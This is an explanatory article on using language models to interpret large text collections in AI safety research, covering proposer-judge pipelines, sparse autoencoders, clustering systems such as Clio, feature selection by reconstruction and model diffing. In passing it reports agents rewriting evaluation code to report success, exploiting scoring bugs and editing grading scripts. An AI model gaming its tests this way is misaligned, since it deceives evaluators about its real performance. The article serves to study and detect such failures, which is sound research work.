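# Using language models to interpret datasets in AI safety research

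## What it means for a language model to interpret a dataset

Interpreting a dataset with a language model means giving the model a collection of texts too large for anyone to read and getting back plain-language statements about what recurs in it, how it differs from another collection, or which traits of a text go along with some outcome. Researchers in AI safety do this because most of their evidence is text. When they test an AI agent, a system that works through a task on its own with tools such as a web browser or a command line, each run produces a transcript, which is the full record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. One run can take thousands of actions, and a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks, produces a transcript for every attempt by every agent at every task. A month of conversations between a popular chatbot and its users is an even larger dataset.

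### What a score leaves out

Most agent benchmarks report only the share of tasks an agent passed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that people conclude much more from this number than it supports. The score doesn't show whether an agent that fixed a bug understood the code or copied the repair from the project's version history. It also doesn't show whether an agent failed because it lacked the skill or because the testers left out a tool it needed.

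Kirgis and colleagues use τ-Bench Airline as their worked example. In this benchmark of 50 tasks, an agent handles customer service for an airline and exchanges messages with a simulated customer. Thirteen agents attempted each task five times, and on average an agent solved 20.8% of the tasks on all five attempts. Kirgis and colleagues had language models read the transcripts and judge whether each answer deserved a pass, then checked the results by hand. They concluded that 25 of the tasks were faulty because the official answer contradicted the airline's policy, the customer's instructions were ambiguous, or the database was wrong. On the remaining 25 tasks, the average was 40.0%.

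The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because dropping the faulty tasks was bound to raise the average a good deal. The search had begun with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and the two averages imply that agents reliably solved the faulty ones less than 2% of the time. Still, the faults seem to be real, since another group had independently found many of the same ones, and no one could have told a broken task from a hard one by the scores alone.

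Evaluators can write an automatic check for a problem they already know about. Such a check, called a scanner, looks for one defined signal in transcripts, either by matching strings or by asking a language model. String matching takes little compute but is brittle. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched for refusals using the strings "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few but missed clear refusals that were worded differently. A language model copes better with varied wording, but somebody still has to tell it what to look for, so evaluators will not have a scanner for an exploit they did not imagine. Agents have rewritten evaluation code so that it reported success, and have exploited scoring bugs that the designers had not foreseen.

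### Discovery and measurement

Interpreting a dataset involves two tasks, discovery and measurement. Discovery means finding which patterns are in the texts, as in "In what ways do these agents cheat?" Measurement means estimating a given pattern's prevalence, the true share of texts in which it holds, as in "In what share of these transcripts does the agent edit the grading script?" Social scientists who work with text already separate the two, and Stanford University's description of the textbook *Text as Data* lists them as separate core tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same distinction in machine-learning terms. The concept is an input in measurement, as when a researcher asks whether a text mentions dogs, and the output in discovery, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline.

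People often confuse discovering a pattern with measuring how common it is, and language models make this easy to do. A model that reads forty transcripts and writes "many of the agents give up early" has discovered something worth checking, but it hasn't measured anything, even though "many" suggests it has.

The jobs also call for different standards of proof. A handful of confirmed cases is enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases. A person can check each one, so the main risk is missing a case. An evaluator who claims that some habit makes agents fail more often also has to worry about false alarms, since both kinds of error bias the estimate.

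An analyst who forms categories from a set of texts and then estimates an effect on those same texts will tend to find one, because the categories already fit chance patterns in those texts. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, point out that even well-meaning analysts make this mistake. They recommend splitting the texts, discovering the categories on one part and estimating the effect on the other, which is called held-out data. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, had their system search one half of every collection and had people test its findings on the other half.

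### Proposing and checking

Nearly all the methods use the same two steps. First, a language model acting as the proposer reads a sample of the texts and writes candidate statements about them. Then a language model acting as the judge decides, one text at a time, whether each statement holds, usually on many more texts than the proposer saw.

A judge must be able to check the statements. A feature here is a yes/no statement in plain language about a single text, such as "the reply refuses the request". "The replies vary in tone" is not a feature, because it can't be true or false of a single reply. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) represents a feature as a function $\phi: X \to \{0,1\}$, where $X$ is the set of texts, 0 means no, 1 means yes, and a language model supplies the answer.

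In an invented example, a chatbot has given ten short replies. The proposer reads only the first four and writes two features: "the reply refuses the request" and "the reply apologises". The judge checks all ten replies for both features. The last column gives the answers of a careful person who also checked for refusals, knowing what each user had asked for.

| | Reply | Judge: refuses? | Judge: apologises? | Person: refuses? |
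|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorry, I can't help you pick a lock. | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | My apologies, the capital is Canberra. | no | yes | no |
| 3 | I won't write that email for you. | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | Sorry for the mix-up: the train leaves at 9:40. | no | yes | no |
| 5 | Boil the eggs for eight minutes. | no | no | no |
| 6 | Let's talk about something more cheerful. | no | no | yes |
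| 7 | You can't divide by zero, so the formula fails. | yes | no | no |
| 8 | That is not something I do. | yes | no | yes |
| 9 | Here is your poem about the sea. | no | no | no |
| 10 | I would rather hear about your weekend. | no | no | yes |

Across all ten replies, the judge counts four refusals and three apologies. Three of the four replies in the proposer's sample apologise and two refuse, so someone relying on that sample alone would wrongly report that the chatbot apologises more often than it refuses.

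The judge also makes mistakes. It took the "can't" in reply 7 for a refusal, and it missed replies 6 and 10, where the chatbot changes the subject. Precision is the share of the judge's yes answers that are right, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Recall is the share of the true cases that the judge found, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Researchers often combine them into the F1 score, which is $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$ and comes to about 0.67 here. The judge puts the prevalence of refusal at 40%, when it is really 50%. This estimate is fairly close even though the judge got three of the ten replies wrong, because its false alarm cancelled one of its misses, so a plausible prevalence is only weak evidence that a judge is good.

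Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes report content that is plainly absent and lose track of details in long transcripts. Requiring the judge to cite the passage it relies on helps, as does splitting long transcripts into pieces. Zhong and colleagues compared a judge's scores with those of crowd workers across a small set of findings and got a rank correlation of 0.71. The judge also tended to overstate differences. It found that reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the parent airline by 38 percentage points, while people found a difference of 16 points. Some of this discrepancy may come from the trap described above rather than from the judge, because the judge scored the half of the data that the proposer had searched, while people scored the held-out half.

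The checking step is imperfect but useful. Zhong and colleagues built 300 pairs of artificial collections and planted a difference in each pair to see whether the system would recover it. With GPT-4 as proposer and a stated goal for the search, a candidate picked at random matched the planted difference 8% of the time, while the candidate that the judge scored highest matched it 27% of the time. Both rates are low, and the models date from 2023, but selecting by the judge's score more than tripled the match rate.

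### Embeddings, clusters and sparse autoencoders

Checking takes the most computation, since a hundred features on ten thousand texts require a million judgements. Many proposed features are also near-duplicates, so most systems thin out the candidates first. They turn each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together, and then cluster the candidates, which means grouping those with nearby embeddings. For example, "mentions rude staff" and "complains that staff were unprofessional" should fall in the same group, so one of them can be removed. Bravansky and colleagues keep one feature per cluster and by default drop any feature that holds in fewer than 5% of texts, then choose among the rest by how well they help a model reconstruct the original texts. That threshold makes sense for describing a dataset, but a safety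 researcher might want to lower it, since the behaviour of interest may occur in one transcript out of a thousand.

Candidates can also come from inside a model. As a language model reads a text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, in which a single number usually takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites these activations as a few active units out of many thousands. In the common form that Peng and colleagues describe, the SAE takes a vector $x$ of activations, computes a longer vector $z$, sets all but the $K$ largest entries to zero, and rebuilds the original from what is left:

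$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to make the squared error $\|\hat{x} - x\|^2$ small. Because only a few units can be active for any one text, each unit tends to represent one recognisable concept. To label a unit, researchers show a language model some texts on which the unit is strongly active and some on which it is not, and ask what the active ones share. The reader model is the model whose activations the SAE uses. It can be different from the model that wrote the texts, so the technique also works on transcripts from a system whose internals researchers cannot access.

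SAEs also show why discovery and measurement need separate names. In one evaluation that Peng and colleagues review, which covered 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE units did not beat classifiers that used the raw activations. That makes sense, because a compressed copy of the activations can lose information but cannot add any. The result led some researchers to dismiss SAEs, but those tasks all started from a known concept. Peng and colleagues argue that the advantage of an SAE is that it provides a long list of concepts that nobody had to name beforehand.

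### Where the scheme came from

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave the propose-and-check scheme its present form in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They started with two collections of text and searched for a statement that is true more often of texts in one than in the other. Their proposer, GPT-3, could take in about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, enough for five texts from each collection. Because only ten texts fit, they trained a small classifier to tell the collections apart and drew some of the samples from the texts it classified most confidently. This procedure produced 60 candidate statements per comparison.

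A separate question-answering model then checked each candidate statement on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, and classified whether the statement fitted the first text better than the second. The candidate's score was, in effect, how often the statement alone would be enough to tell which text came from which collection. The five highest-scoring candidates became the output.

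They tested this on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described what set the positive class apart. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, with no extra training or checker, came close to the human description on 4 of the 54 (7%). Adding the checker raised that to 17. Training the proposer on examples of the task raised it to 33 (61%), and a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached 41 (76%). The scoring was somewhat generous, since a system needed only one good description among its five, and the researchers did the rating themselves, although they did not know which system had written each description.

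One finding that was new to the field concerned SUBJ, a dataset that several research groups had used to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced SUBJ and confirmed that its makers had collected the sentences from these two sources.

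Older tools for interpreting datasets count words. Comparing word and phrase frequencies shows which expressions distinguish one collection from another, and a topic model sorts a collection into themes, each represented by a set of words with probabilities. A person then has to guess what the lists of words mean. A sentence such as "refers to illegal immigrants as criminals" is already readable, can cover texts that share no vocabulary, and can be tested by a judge on new texts. In their 2023 follow-up, Zhong and colleagues added that word-based methods pick up any difference, whereas researchers can tell a language model the goal of the search. They still recommended the new method as a complement to the old ones, which sometimes work better. For example, the 2022 system found that spam messages contain more hyperlinks, but its checker detected hyperlinks less reliably than a simple rule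 would have.

### Uses in safety research

Safety researchers search agent transcripts and user conversations for failure modes. They also compare the outputs of two models to find systematic differences in behaviour, a practice called model diffing. They search large collections of jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get a model past its safeguards, for attack strategies. They search preference data, in which people have chosen between two answers to the same prompt, for the traits that people reward.

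In all of these, the method can miss a pattern. For example, a proposer that saw only the first four replies in the table could not have noticed that the chatbot avoids requests by changing the subject. The method can also report a pattern that is not there, when the proposer generalizes too far from a small sample and the judge confirms the pattern too readily.

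## Extracting a set of features from one dataset

When an analyst has a single collection of texts, without labels or a second collection to compare it with, there is no outcome or difference to explain. Countless statements are true of a given text, such as that it is in English, contains a comma or mentions eggs, so a procedure for extracting features needs a rule for choosing among them. The analyst can rely on a language model's judgment of what is notable, keep features that many texts share, or keep features that help a model predict the texts word by word.

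### Asking a model directly

Most people would first try pasting a sample of the texts into one prompt and asking for a list of features. This procedure uses the least compute, since it takes a single call plus the work of judging the features afterwards.

The most obvious limit of direct prompting is context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When Bravansky and colleagues used direct prompting as the baseline for their method, they could show GPT-4o only 100 texts at a time. If a behaviour occurs in one text in a hundred, a random sample of 100 from a large collection has a 37% chance of not containing it.

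The analyst also has little control over how specific the features are. Asking for 50 features sets the length of the list, but the model may still put "discusses sport" next to "mentions a missed penalty kick". Asking for broader or narrower features helps somewhat, but the analyst can't tell from the list whether the model applied the same standard throughout.

Newer models can read far more at once, which has reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) generated 200 cover letters for a job advertisement and planted 16 traits that varied between letters, such as years of experience and open-source work. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, read all 200 letters in one prompt and proposed features. A cheaper model then scored every letter on each feature. The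 scores tracked 13 of the 16 planted traits, at a cost of $0.26. Averaging scores from several agents raised the cost to $3.42 and recovered the same 13, so the other three were missing from the proposed features rather than badly scored.

Dividing the letters among several agents and merging their lists did worse, at 12 of 16. What did work was asking how two letters differed, over many pairs, and grouping the answers into shared features. Arnaudo and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the answers. If letters $i$ and $j$ have unknown scores $s_{i,k}$ and $s_{j,k}$ on feature $k$, with difference $\Delta = s_{i,k} - s_{j,k}$, the model assumes

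$$P(\text{feature } k \text{ comes up}) = \sigma(\log(2\cosh \Delta) + \gamma_k), \qquad P(\text{first letter wins} \mid k \text{ comes up}) = \sigma(\Delta + \beta),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The term $\log(2\cosh\Delta)$ grows with the size of the difference in either direction, so a feature is more likely to come up when the letters differ more on it. The offset $\gamma_k$ absorbs the language model's habit of mentioning some features more than others, and $\beta$ absorbs any preference for the letter it saw first.

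This method recovered all 16 traits for $3.45. Most of the gain in discovery seems to come from the comparisons, because ordinary scoring of the features they produced already tracked 15 of them. The statistical model mainly improved the list by dropping features with unreliable scores, which cut it from 32 to 21. The letters were an easy case in some ways, since a language model wrote them and the planted traits varied almost independently. Even so, a strong 2026 model given the whole dataset left out three of the traits.

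A second experiment by Arnaudo and colleagues suggests that a prompted list of features may also depend little on the data. They used exchanges from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. GPT-5.4 proposed 42 features after reading a sample of exchanges, and 16 more in a separate run in which it saw only a description of the task. On 800 held-out pairs of replies, the features written without data predicted the persuasive reply 61.3% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the features written from the sample and 62.1% for the 16 features retained from pairwise comparisons. These differences are small relative to the margins of error, and reply length alone gave 59.3% accuracy.

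The 16 features written without data overlapped more than those drawn from comparisons. Together they had about as much independent variation as four uncorrelated features, compared with six or seven for 16 features drawn from comparisons. An analyst who suspects that a list reflects the model's general knowledge can run the same request without the texts and check how many of the same features appear.

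### Labelling every text and clustering the labels

Researchers can also have a model read every text separately and search for common patterns afterwards. In one exploratory project, researchers did this with 100,000 chat transcripts from Gemini, Google's family of language models. They split each transcript into the user's turns, the model's thoughts and the model's responses, and asked a language model for 10 to 20 notable features of each piece. They turned every feature into an embedding and clustered the embeddings separately for the three kinds of text. A language model then read 100 randomly chosen members of each cluster and named the cluster in about five words. The process produced 20,000 features.

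The labelling prompt strongly influences which features are found. In this one, the researchers gave examples ranging from "Uses emojis" to signs that the model suspects it is being evaluated, and asked for features that were surprising, distinct from each other, and neither too broad nor too narrow. They also had to decide how much to show the labelling model. It saw one piece at a time, so it could describe a response but not compare it with the request. A reply that avoids a request by changing the subject, like two of those in the invented table earlier, would look like ordinary small talk.

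The number of clusters determines how specific the features are. Anthropic's system for studying conversations with its Claude models, described in *Clio* (2024), arranges clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move between broad and narrow groups instead of settling on one number. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies attacks on Clio's privacy protections, the model that describes a cluster also sees samples from other clusters. This should help it avoid names that would fit half the dataset.

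In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the general method can sort conversations by topic, but weaker evidence that it can sort them by behaviours such as flattery or evasion, which can occur in a conversation on any topic.

The main advantage of the recipe is that it needs relatively few language model calls on a large dataset. Labelling three pieces of each of 100,000 transcripts takes about 300,000 calls, whereas judging 20,000 features against every transcript would take two billion judgements. *TeCoFeS* (2025) describes a variant that needs even fewer calls, in which a language model labels only a small, carefully chosen sample and embeddings are used to extend the labels to the remaining texts. This relies on texts with similar embeddings having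 the same label.

However, a model asked to list 10 to 20 notable features of a response may leave out its use of emojis, whereas a judge asked whether the response uses emojis has to answer yes or no. A missing label therefore doesn't mean that the feature is absent, and the size of a cluster is a poor estimate of how common its feature is. To measure that, an analyst still has to turn the cluster's name into a feature for a judge to check.

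The Gemini project worked well as a source of candidates. The researchers had a language model rate the clusters by how interesting a safety researcher would find them. The highly rated clusters included thoughts about how many tokens the model being studied could still generate, thoughts about whether a scenario was real or a roleplay, and cases where the model got stuck in a loop.

Predicting the model's behaviour went much less well, and mostly failed. For each of the 1,000 most common thought and response clusters, the researchers trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to predict the cluster from the features of the user's turns. The best F1 scores for responses were 0.89 for HTTP status codes, predicted most strongly by dependence on external resources; 0.85 for Portuguese, by Portuguese phrases in the user's message; and 0.84 for three-dimensional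 coordinates, by requests for voxel art, which is built out of small cubes. The Portuguese result is obvious without a language model. For thoughts, the best score was 0.78, for estimating someone's age, and the fifth best was only 0.53.

The reason for this failure is unclear. The model's behaviour may depend on details of the request that short labels omit, or the labels may be too noisy to predict, since the labelling model may mention a trait in one response and miss it in the next. Labelling the same transcripts twice would give some idea of the highest achievable scores. A high F1 is also hard to achieve for uncommon features, because even a low false positive rate across many thousands of transcripts can produce far more false positives than there are true cases.

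### Selecting features by reconstruction

Clustering shows which features recur, but an analyst with room for only twenty still has to choose which to keep. Bravansky and colleagues choose by reconstruction, keeping the features that make the original texts easiest for a language model to predict.

In the first step of the procedure, GPT-4o compares each text with five others chosen at random and writes five features, each of ten words or fewer, that set the text apart. This covers the whole collection, even though no prompt contains more than six texts. A collection of 500 texts produces 2,500 candidate features.

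To reduce the number of candidates, the method groups them into as many clusters as there are texts and keeps one random candidate from each cluster. GPT-4o then judges whether each remaining feature holds in each text, ten features per call. With 500 candidates and 500 texts, this takes 250,000 judgements in 25,000 calls. The 5% threshold described earlier removes any feature that holds in fewer than 25 of the 500 texts.

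The last step uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. If a reply has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

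To see how much a set of features $\phi$ helps, Bravansky and colleagues write the features that hold for a text into the prompt, one per line, and compute the perplexity of the text that follows. They average this over the $N$ texts of the dataset $D$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(D \mid \phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{PPL}\left(x^{(n)} \mid \phi(x^{(n)})\right).$$

Averaging per text, rather than pooling all the tokens, stops long texts from dominating. But it gives extra weight to texts that are hard to predict, because reducing a perplexity of 20 by 10% lowers the average more than reducing a perplexity of 8 by 10%.

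The selection is greedy, meaning it adds one feature at a time and never removes one. At each step, it tries every remaining candidate and keeps the one that lowers the average most. The table shows a first step with three candidates and four of the replies from the earlier example, using invented perplexities.

| Reply | No features | "refuses the request" | "apologises" | "is written in English" |
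|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry, I can't help you pick a lock. | 12 | 9 | 10 | 12.1 |
| My apologies, the capital is Canberra. | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19.9 |
| I won't write that email for you. | 16 | 12 | 16 | 16.1 |
| Boil the eggs for eight minutes. | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7.9 |
| **Average** | **14** | **12.25** | **13.25** | **14** |

The procedure first selects "refuses the request" because it lowers the average the most, by 1.75. "Is written in English" is true of every reply but doesn't lower the average, because the model would predict English anyway. In the second step, the prompt already includes the fact that the first reply is a refusal, so adding that it also apologises might lower its perplexity only from 9 to 8. With the second reply again falling from 20 to 19, the average goes from 12.25 to 11.75. The procedure still adds "apologises", but the feature's contribution has shrunk from 0.75 to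 0.5 because it partly repeats what is already in the prompt. A near-copy of "refuses the request" would contribute almost nothing, so the procedure avoids redundant features. It stops when it reaches the number of features the analyst asked for, or when no candidate lowers the average.

Only texts that have a feature need a new calculation, as the unchanged numbers in the table suggest, and this saves a lot of computation. It also means that the method never uses the absence of a feature as information. If nearly every reply in a dataset gives a source, the few that don't are interesting, but the method can only detect this if one of the candidate features is "gives no source". The inequality signs in the published pseudocode are the wrong way round for perplexity, so an implementation that followed it literally would select the features that make the texts harder to predict.

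A deeper limitation is that a behaviour can be important but affect too few words to change the perplexity much. If a coding agent changes one line of the script that grades it, the thousands of other lines in the transcript look the same, so a feature describing the change would barely lower the perplexity. Features describing topic and style will tend to come first, because topic and style affect almost every sentence.

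### How well reconstruction recovers known classes

Bravansky and colleagues tested their procedure on Wikipedia entries from DBpedia, New York Times articles and Amazon reviews, all of which people had already categorized. For each source, they drew three separate collections of 500 texts, with 100 from each of five classes, and averaged the results. They did not give the procedure the class labels. They calculated the perplexities with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model.

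They used three measures. For class coverage, they found the feature whose yes/no answers correlated best with membership in each class, then averaged those correlations over the five classes. Reconstruction accuracy is how often a logistic regression correctly predicts a text's class from its features. Semantic preservation is how many of the five classes shared their meaning with at least one feature, as judged by another language model. The table gives the results for 50 features, with the direct prompt to GPT-4o as the baseline.

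| Dataset | Method | Class coverage | Reconstruction accuracy | Classes matched in meaning (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | Prompt | 0.911 | 99.5% | 0.67 |
| DBpedia | Reconstruction | 0.929 | 99.4% | 3.33 |
| New York Times | Prompt | 0.546 | 73.1% | 0.00 |
| New York Times | Reconstruction | 0.723 | 86.5% | 0.67 |
| Amazon | Prompt | 0.585 | 73.6% | 1.33 |
| Amazon | Reconstruction | 0.632 | 76.8% | 2.67 |

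Reconstruction does better than prompting in nearly every comparison, but the size of the advantage varies widely. Both methods separate the DBpedia classes almost perfectly. Reconstruction is about three points more accurate on Amazon reviews, and the gap is large only on the news articles. The advantage is bigger for short lists, because the greedy order puts the most useful features first. With ten features, reconstruction reaches 73.1% accuracy on the news articles, compared with 54.7% for the prompted list. The prompted list generally needs about twice as many features as reconstruction to get close to its own best coverage and accuracy.

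The selection step accounts for much of this. On Amazon reviews, a random 50 of the candidate features left after clustering and filtering gave an accuracy of only 68.9%, lower than the direct prompt. Choosing features by perplexity instead raised it to 76.8%.

The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. The baseline in the table asked for features about topics, which was a substantial hint because the classes were topics. Without the hint, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 58.7% on Amazon reviews but rose from 73.1% to 78.7% on the news articles. An analyst with an unlabelled dataset can't measure accuracy this way, so they can't tell which wording to use.

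The comparison is not entirely fair to prompting, because the prompt showed GPT-4o 100 texts once, while the full procedure used all 500 and made tens of thousands of calls. Some of the advantage may come from processing more text. The last column of the table also shows that informative features need not be the ones a person would choose. Fifty features identified the class of a news article 86.5% of the time, yet on average fewer than one of the five classes had a feature with the same meaning.

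Bravansky and colleagues first published the work in February 2025, and both models they used are now old. Arnaudo and colleagues come closest to testing whether a current model with a long context would close the gap by itself, and their result suggests that the gap has narrowed but not closed. They didn't run the reconstruction procedure, though, so their experiment supports building a list from small comparisons but doesn't test selecting features by perplexity.

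It is also unclear whether a test on topics shows that the procedure can find the failures that safety researchers look for. Every class in these collections made up a fifth of the texts, and a class such as books or beauty products affects the vocabulary of a whole review. The failures are mostly rarer and harder to see in the wording. Bravansky and colleagues also applied the procedure to jailbreak prompts and to answers that people had preferred, where the features of interest depend less on topic.

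### Statistical models with sentences as parameters

Sometimes an analyst has a more specific question, such as which kinds of request are becoming more common. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, build features into ordinary statistical models so that the fitted model is readable. Each model gives a text $x$ from the dataset a probability that depends on a list of features $\phi$ and a weight for each, $w$:

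$$p(x \mid \phi, w) \propto e^{w \cdot \phi(x)}.$$

Suppose the features are "is in English", with a weight of −5, and "is sports-related", with a weight of 3. An English text about cooking gets a total of −5, and a Spanish text about football gets 3. The Spanish text is about 3,000 ($e^{8}$) times as likely as the English one.

Different restrictions on the weights produce different models. If each text can use only one feature, the model clusters the texts, and a sentence defines each cluster. If the weights change gradually over time, the model describes trends. If each class has its own weights, the model becomes a classifier, which requires labels.

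The sentences are hard to find because, unlike numbers, they can't be adjusted in small steps. Zhong and colleagues therefore temporarily replace each sentence with a direction in embedding space. Each text gets a score for how closely its embedding points in that direction, instead of a yes/no answer, and a computer can gradually improve the direction until the model fits well. They then sort a sample of texts by this score and ask a language model what the texts near the end of the list have in common. A judge checks the suggested sentences on the sample, and the five whose answers correlate best with the scores are kept. The procedure then repeatedly replaces the least useful sentence by finding a new direction and putting it into words.

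On five collections with known topics, the clusters matched those topics with an average F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.27 for sentences a model wrote when just prompted with samples. The score fell to 0.56 without the directions in embedding space and to 0.53 without the repeated replacement, so both parts help. For trends over time, the method averaged 0.64 and prompting averaged 0.40. The method's average dropped to 0.47 when Zhong and colleagues shuffled the texts, which confirms that it was using the order of the texts. They used GPT-3.5 to write the sentences and a much smaller model as the judge, so the scores, especially those for prompting, are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

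The errors on DBpedia show that matching the specificity of the true classes remains a problem even here. DBpedia has separate classes for plants and animals, but the procedure produced "a specific species of plant or animal" for both. For artists, the best match it found was "music".

The clustering model's formula also favors features that hold in a large share of the texts. A text that belongs to no cluster has a probability of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of texts, and a text in a cluster of $m$ texts has a probability of $1/m$. Adding a first cluster of size $m$ therefore improves the total log-probability by $m\log(N/m)$. With 1,000 texts, the improvement is about 347 for a feature that holds in half of them and about 46 for one that holds in ten. It is greatest for a feature that holds in roughly 37% of the texts. This is reasonable for summarizing what people use a chatbot for,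 but poorly suited to finding something that happens in ten conversations out of a thousand.

Zhong and colleagues used the method for such a summary. They clustered 2,048 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, into six groups and then subdivided the larger ones. One group's description was "requesting graphic design prompts". A topic model run on the same messages represented that kind of request with the words "ar prompt description detailed". They acknowledge that their method is slow, because it needs many calls to the judge, and that the sentences it finds sometimes overlap.

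### Matching the procedure to the purpose

A direct prompt works well for a first look at an unfamiliar dataset. It costs cents, and a strong model will probably find most of the prominent features. If the dataset fits in the context, it makes sense to include all of it, since splitting up the data and merging the resulting feature lists did worse on the cover letters. When the list needs to be complete, comparing texts in pairs seems worth the extra dollars.

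Labelling and clustering suits very large collections, and searches where the analyst doesn't yet know what to look for. It is the only one of these procedures with a realistic chance of finding a behaviour that appears in a few hundred transcripts out of 100,000, as long as the small clusters are kept. Clio removes small clusters to protect privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of the cutoff.

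Selection by reconstruction is the better choice when the list has to be short and the features will be put to further use, for example as inputs to a model that predicts which answers people prefer. It takes a lot of computation for what it returns, and chance has some effect on both the sampling and the greedy search, so Bravansky and colleagues suggest checking the results across several runs. The statistical models of Zhong and colleagues are most suitable when the question already has a structure, such as a trend over time, that a plain list of features would ignore.

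## Describing how two datasets or two models differ

A claim about how two datasets differ is easier to prove wrong than a free-form description of one. If an analyst reports that a chatbot's answers are friendly, a judge will probably agree about most of them, but that doesn't show whether the friendliness is unusual. If the analyst claims instead that a new version is friendlier than the old one, a tester can show a judge each version's answer to the same prompt, hide which version wrote which, and ask which is friendlier. If the two versions are equally friendly, the judge will pick the new one about half the time.

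Comparing two datasets greatly narrows the choice of which true statements to report, because it leaves out the features they share. For example, if two versions of a model both write in English and use commas, a description of their differences will mention neither. When both versions answer the same prompts, most differences in topic also disappear, and the remaining differences are more likely to come from the models.

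*AgentFixer* (2026) gives a small example of the benefit of comparing runs. It uses 26 pairs of runs, each made up of a successful and a failed run of the same task by different models. GPT-4o diagnoses the failure either from the failed run alone or from both runs side by side. In the two cases the paper discusses, the diagnosis from the failed run alone was very general and missed the underlying problem. This is not much evidence, but it fits the cover-letter experiment, where pairwise comparisons also worked best.

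### What safety teams compare

The most obvious use is comparing an old model with a new one. Benchmarks only measure what somebody thought to test, and model diffing is meant to find other differences. A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

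Models also vary from one run to the next, so a team comparing them needs to know how large that variation is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. A 5% change between versions could therefore be a real shift or just run-to-run variation, depending on that baseline.

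Teams also compare a fine-tuned model with the original model. The developer knows what the extra training was supposed to change and wants to find out what else it changed.

Studies of agents often compare passed runs with failed ones. *Gym-Anything* (2026) analyses 2,981 runs of agents operating ordinary software, of which 701 passed. A language model described each run in its own words without being shown the outcome, and a later step compared how common each pattern was in passed and failed runs. Access problems, such as failed logins and unreachable services, took up 23% of the steps in failed runs and 4% in passed ones. Agents switched from the graphical interface to a command line or another tool in 38% of failed runs and 19% of passed ones.

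Hiding the outcome prevents a "failed" label from biasing the describing model towards finding faults, but it doesn't make the two collections of runs comparable. Failed runs come disproportionately from hard tasks, so any behavior that is more common on hard tasks will look like a cause of failure. The best-known example is run length. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 runs in which the widely reported link between long runs and failure reversed once the analysts controlled for task difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares successes and failures under paired designs and also attributes the link to difficulty, but the order in which agents read code, change it and check the change still distinguished successes from failures. Pairing runs by task is the obvious remedy, though it loses some data because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails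 provides no pairs.

### The language-model pipeline

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) developed the procedure that later studies have adapted. It calls each difference a vibe and writes it as an axis with a low and a high end, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o, as the proposer, reads five prompts at a time with both models' answers and lists the axes on which the answers differ. A round usually covers 20 prompts. The program then embeds and clusters the axes, and GPT-4o merges those that mean roughly the same thing, until about ten are left.

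Two cheaper models then act as judges. For each axis $\nu$ and each prompt $p$ with answers $o_A$ and $o_B$, the score is 1 if model A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if they are level or the axis doesn't apply. Judges tend to favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt, so each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0. The average over the dataset $D$ is the separability score:

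$$\text{sep}(\nu) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \nu(p, o_A, o_B).$$

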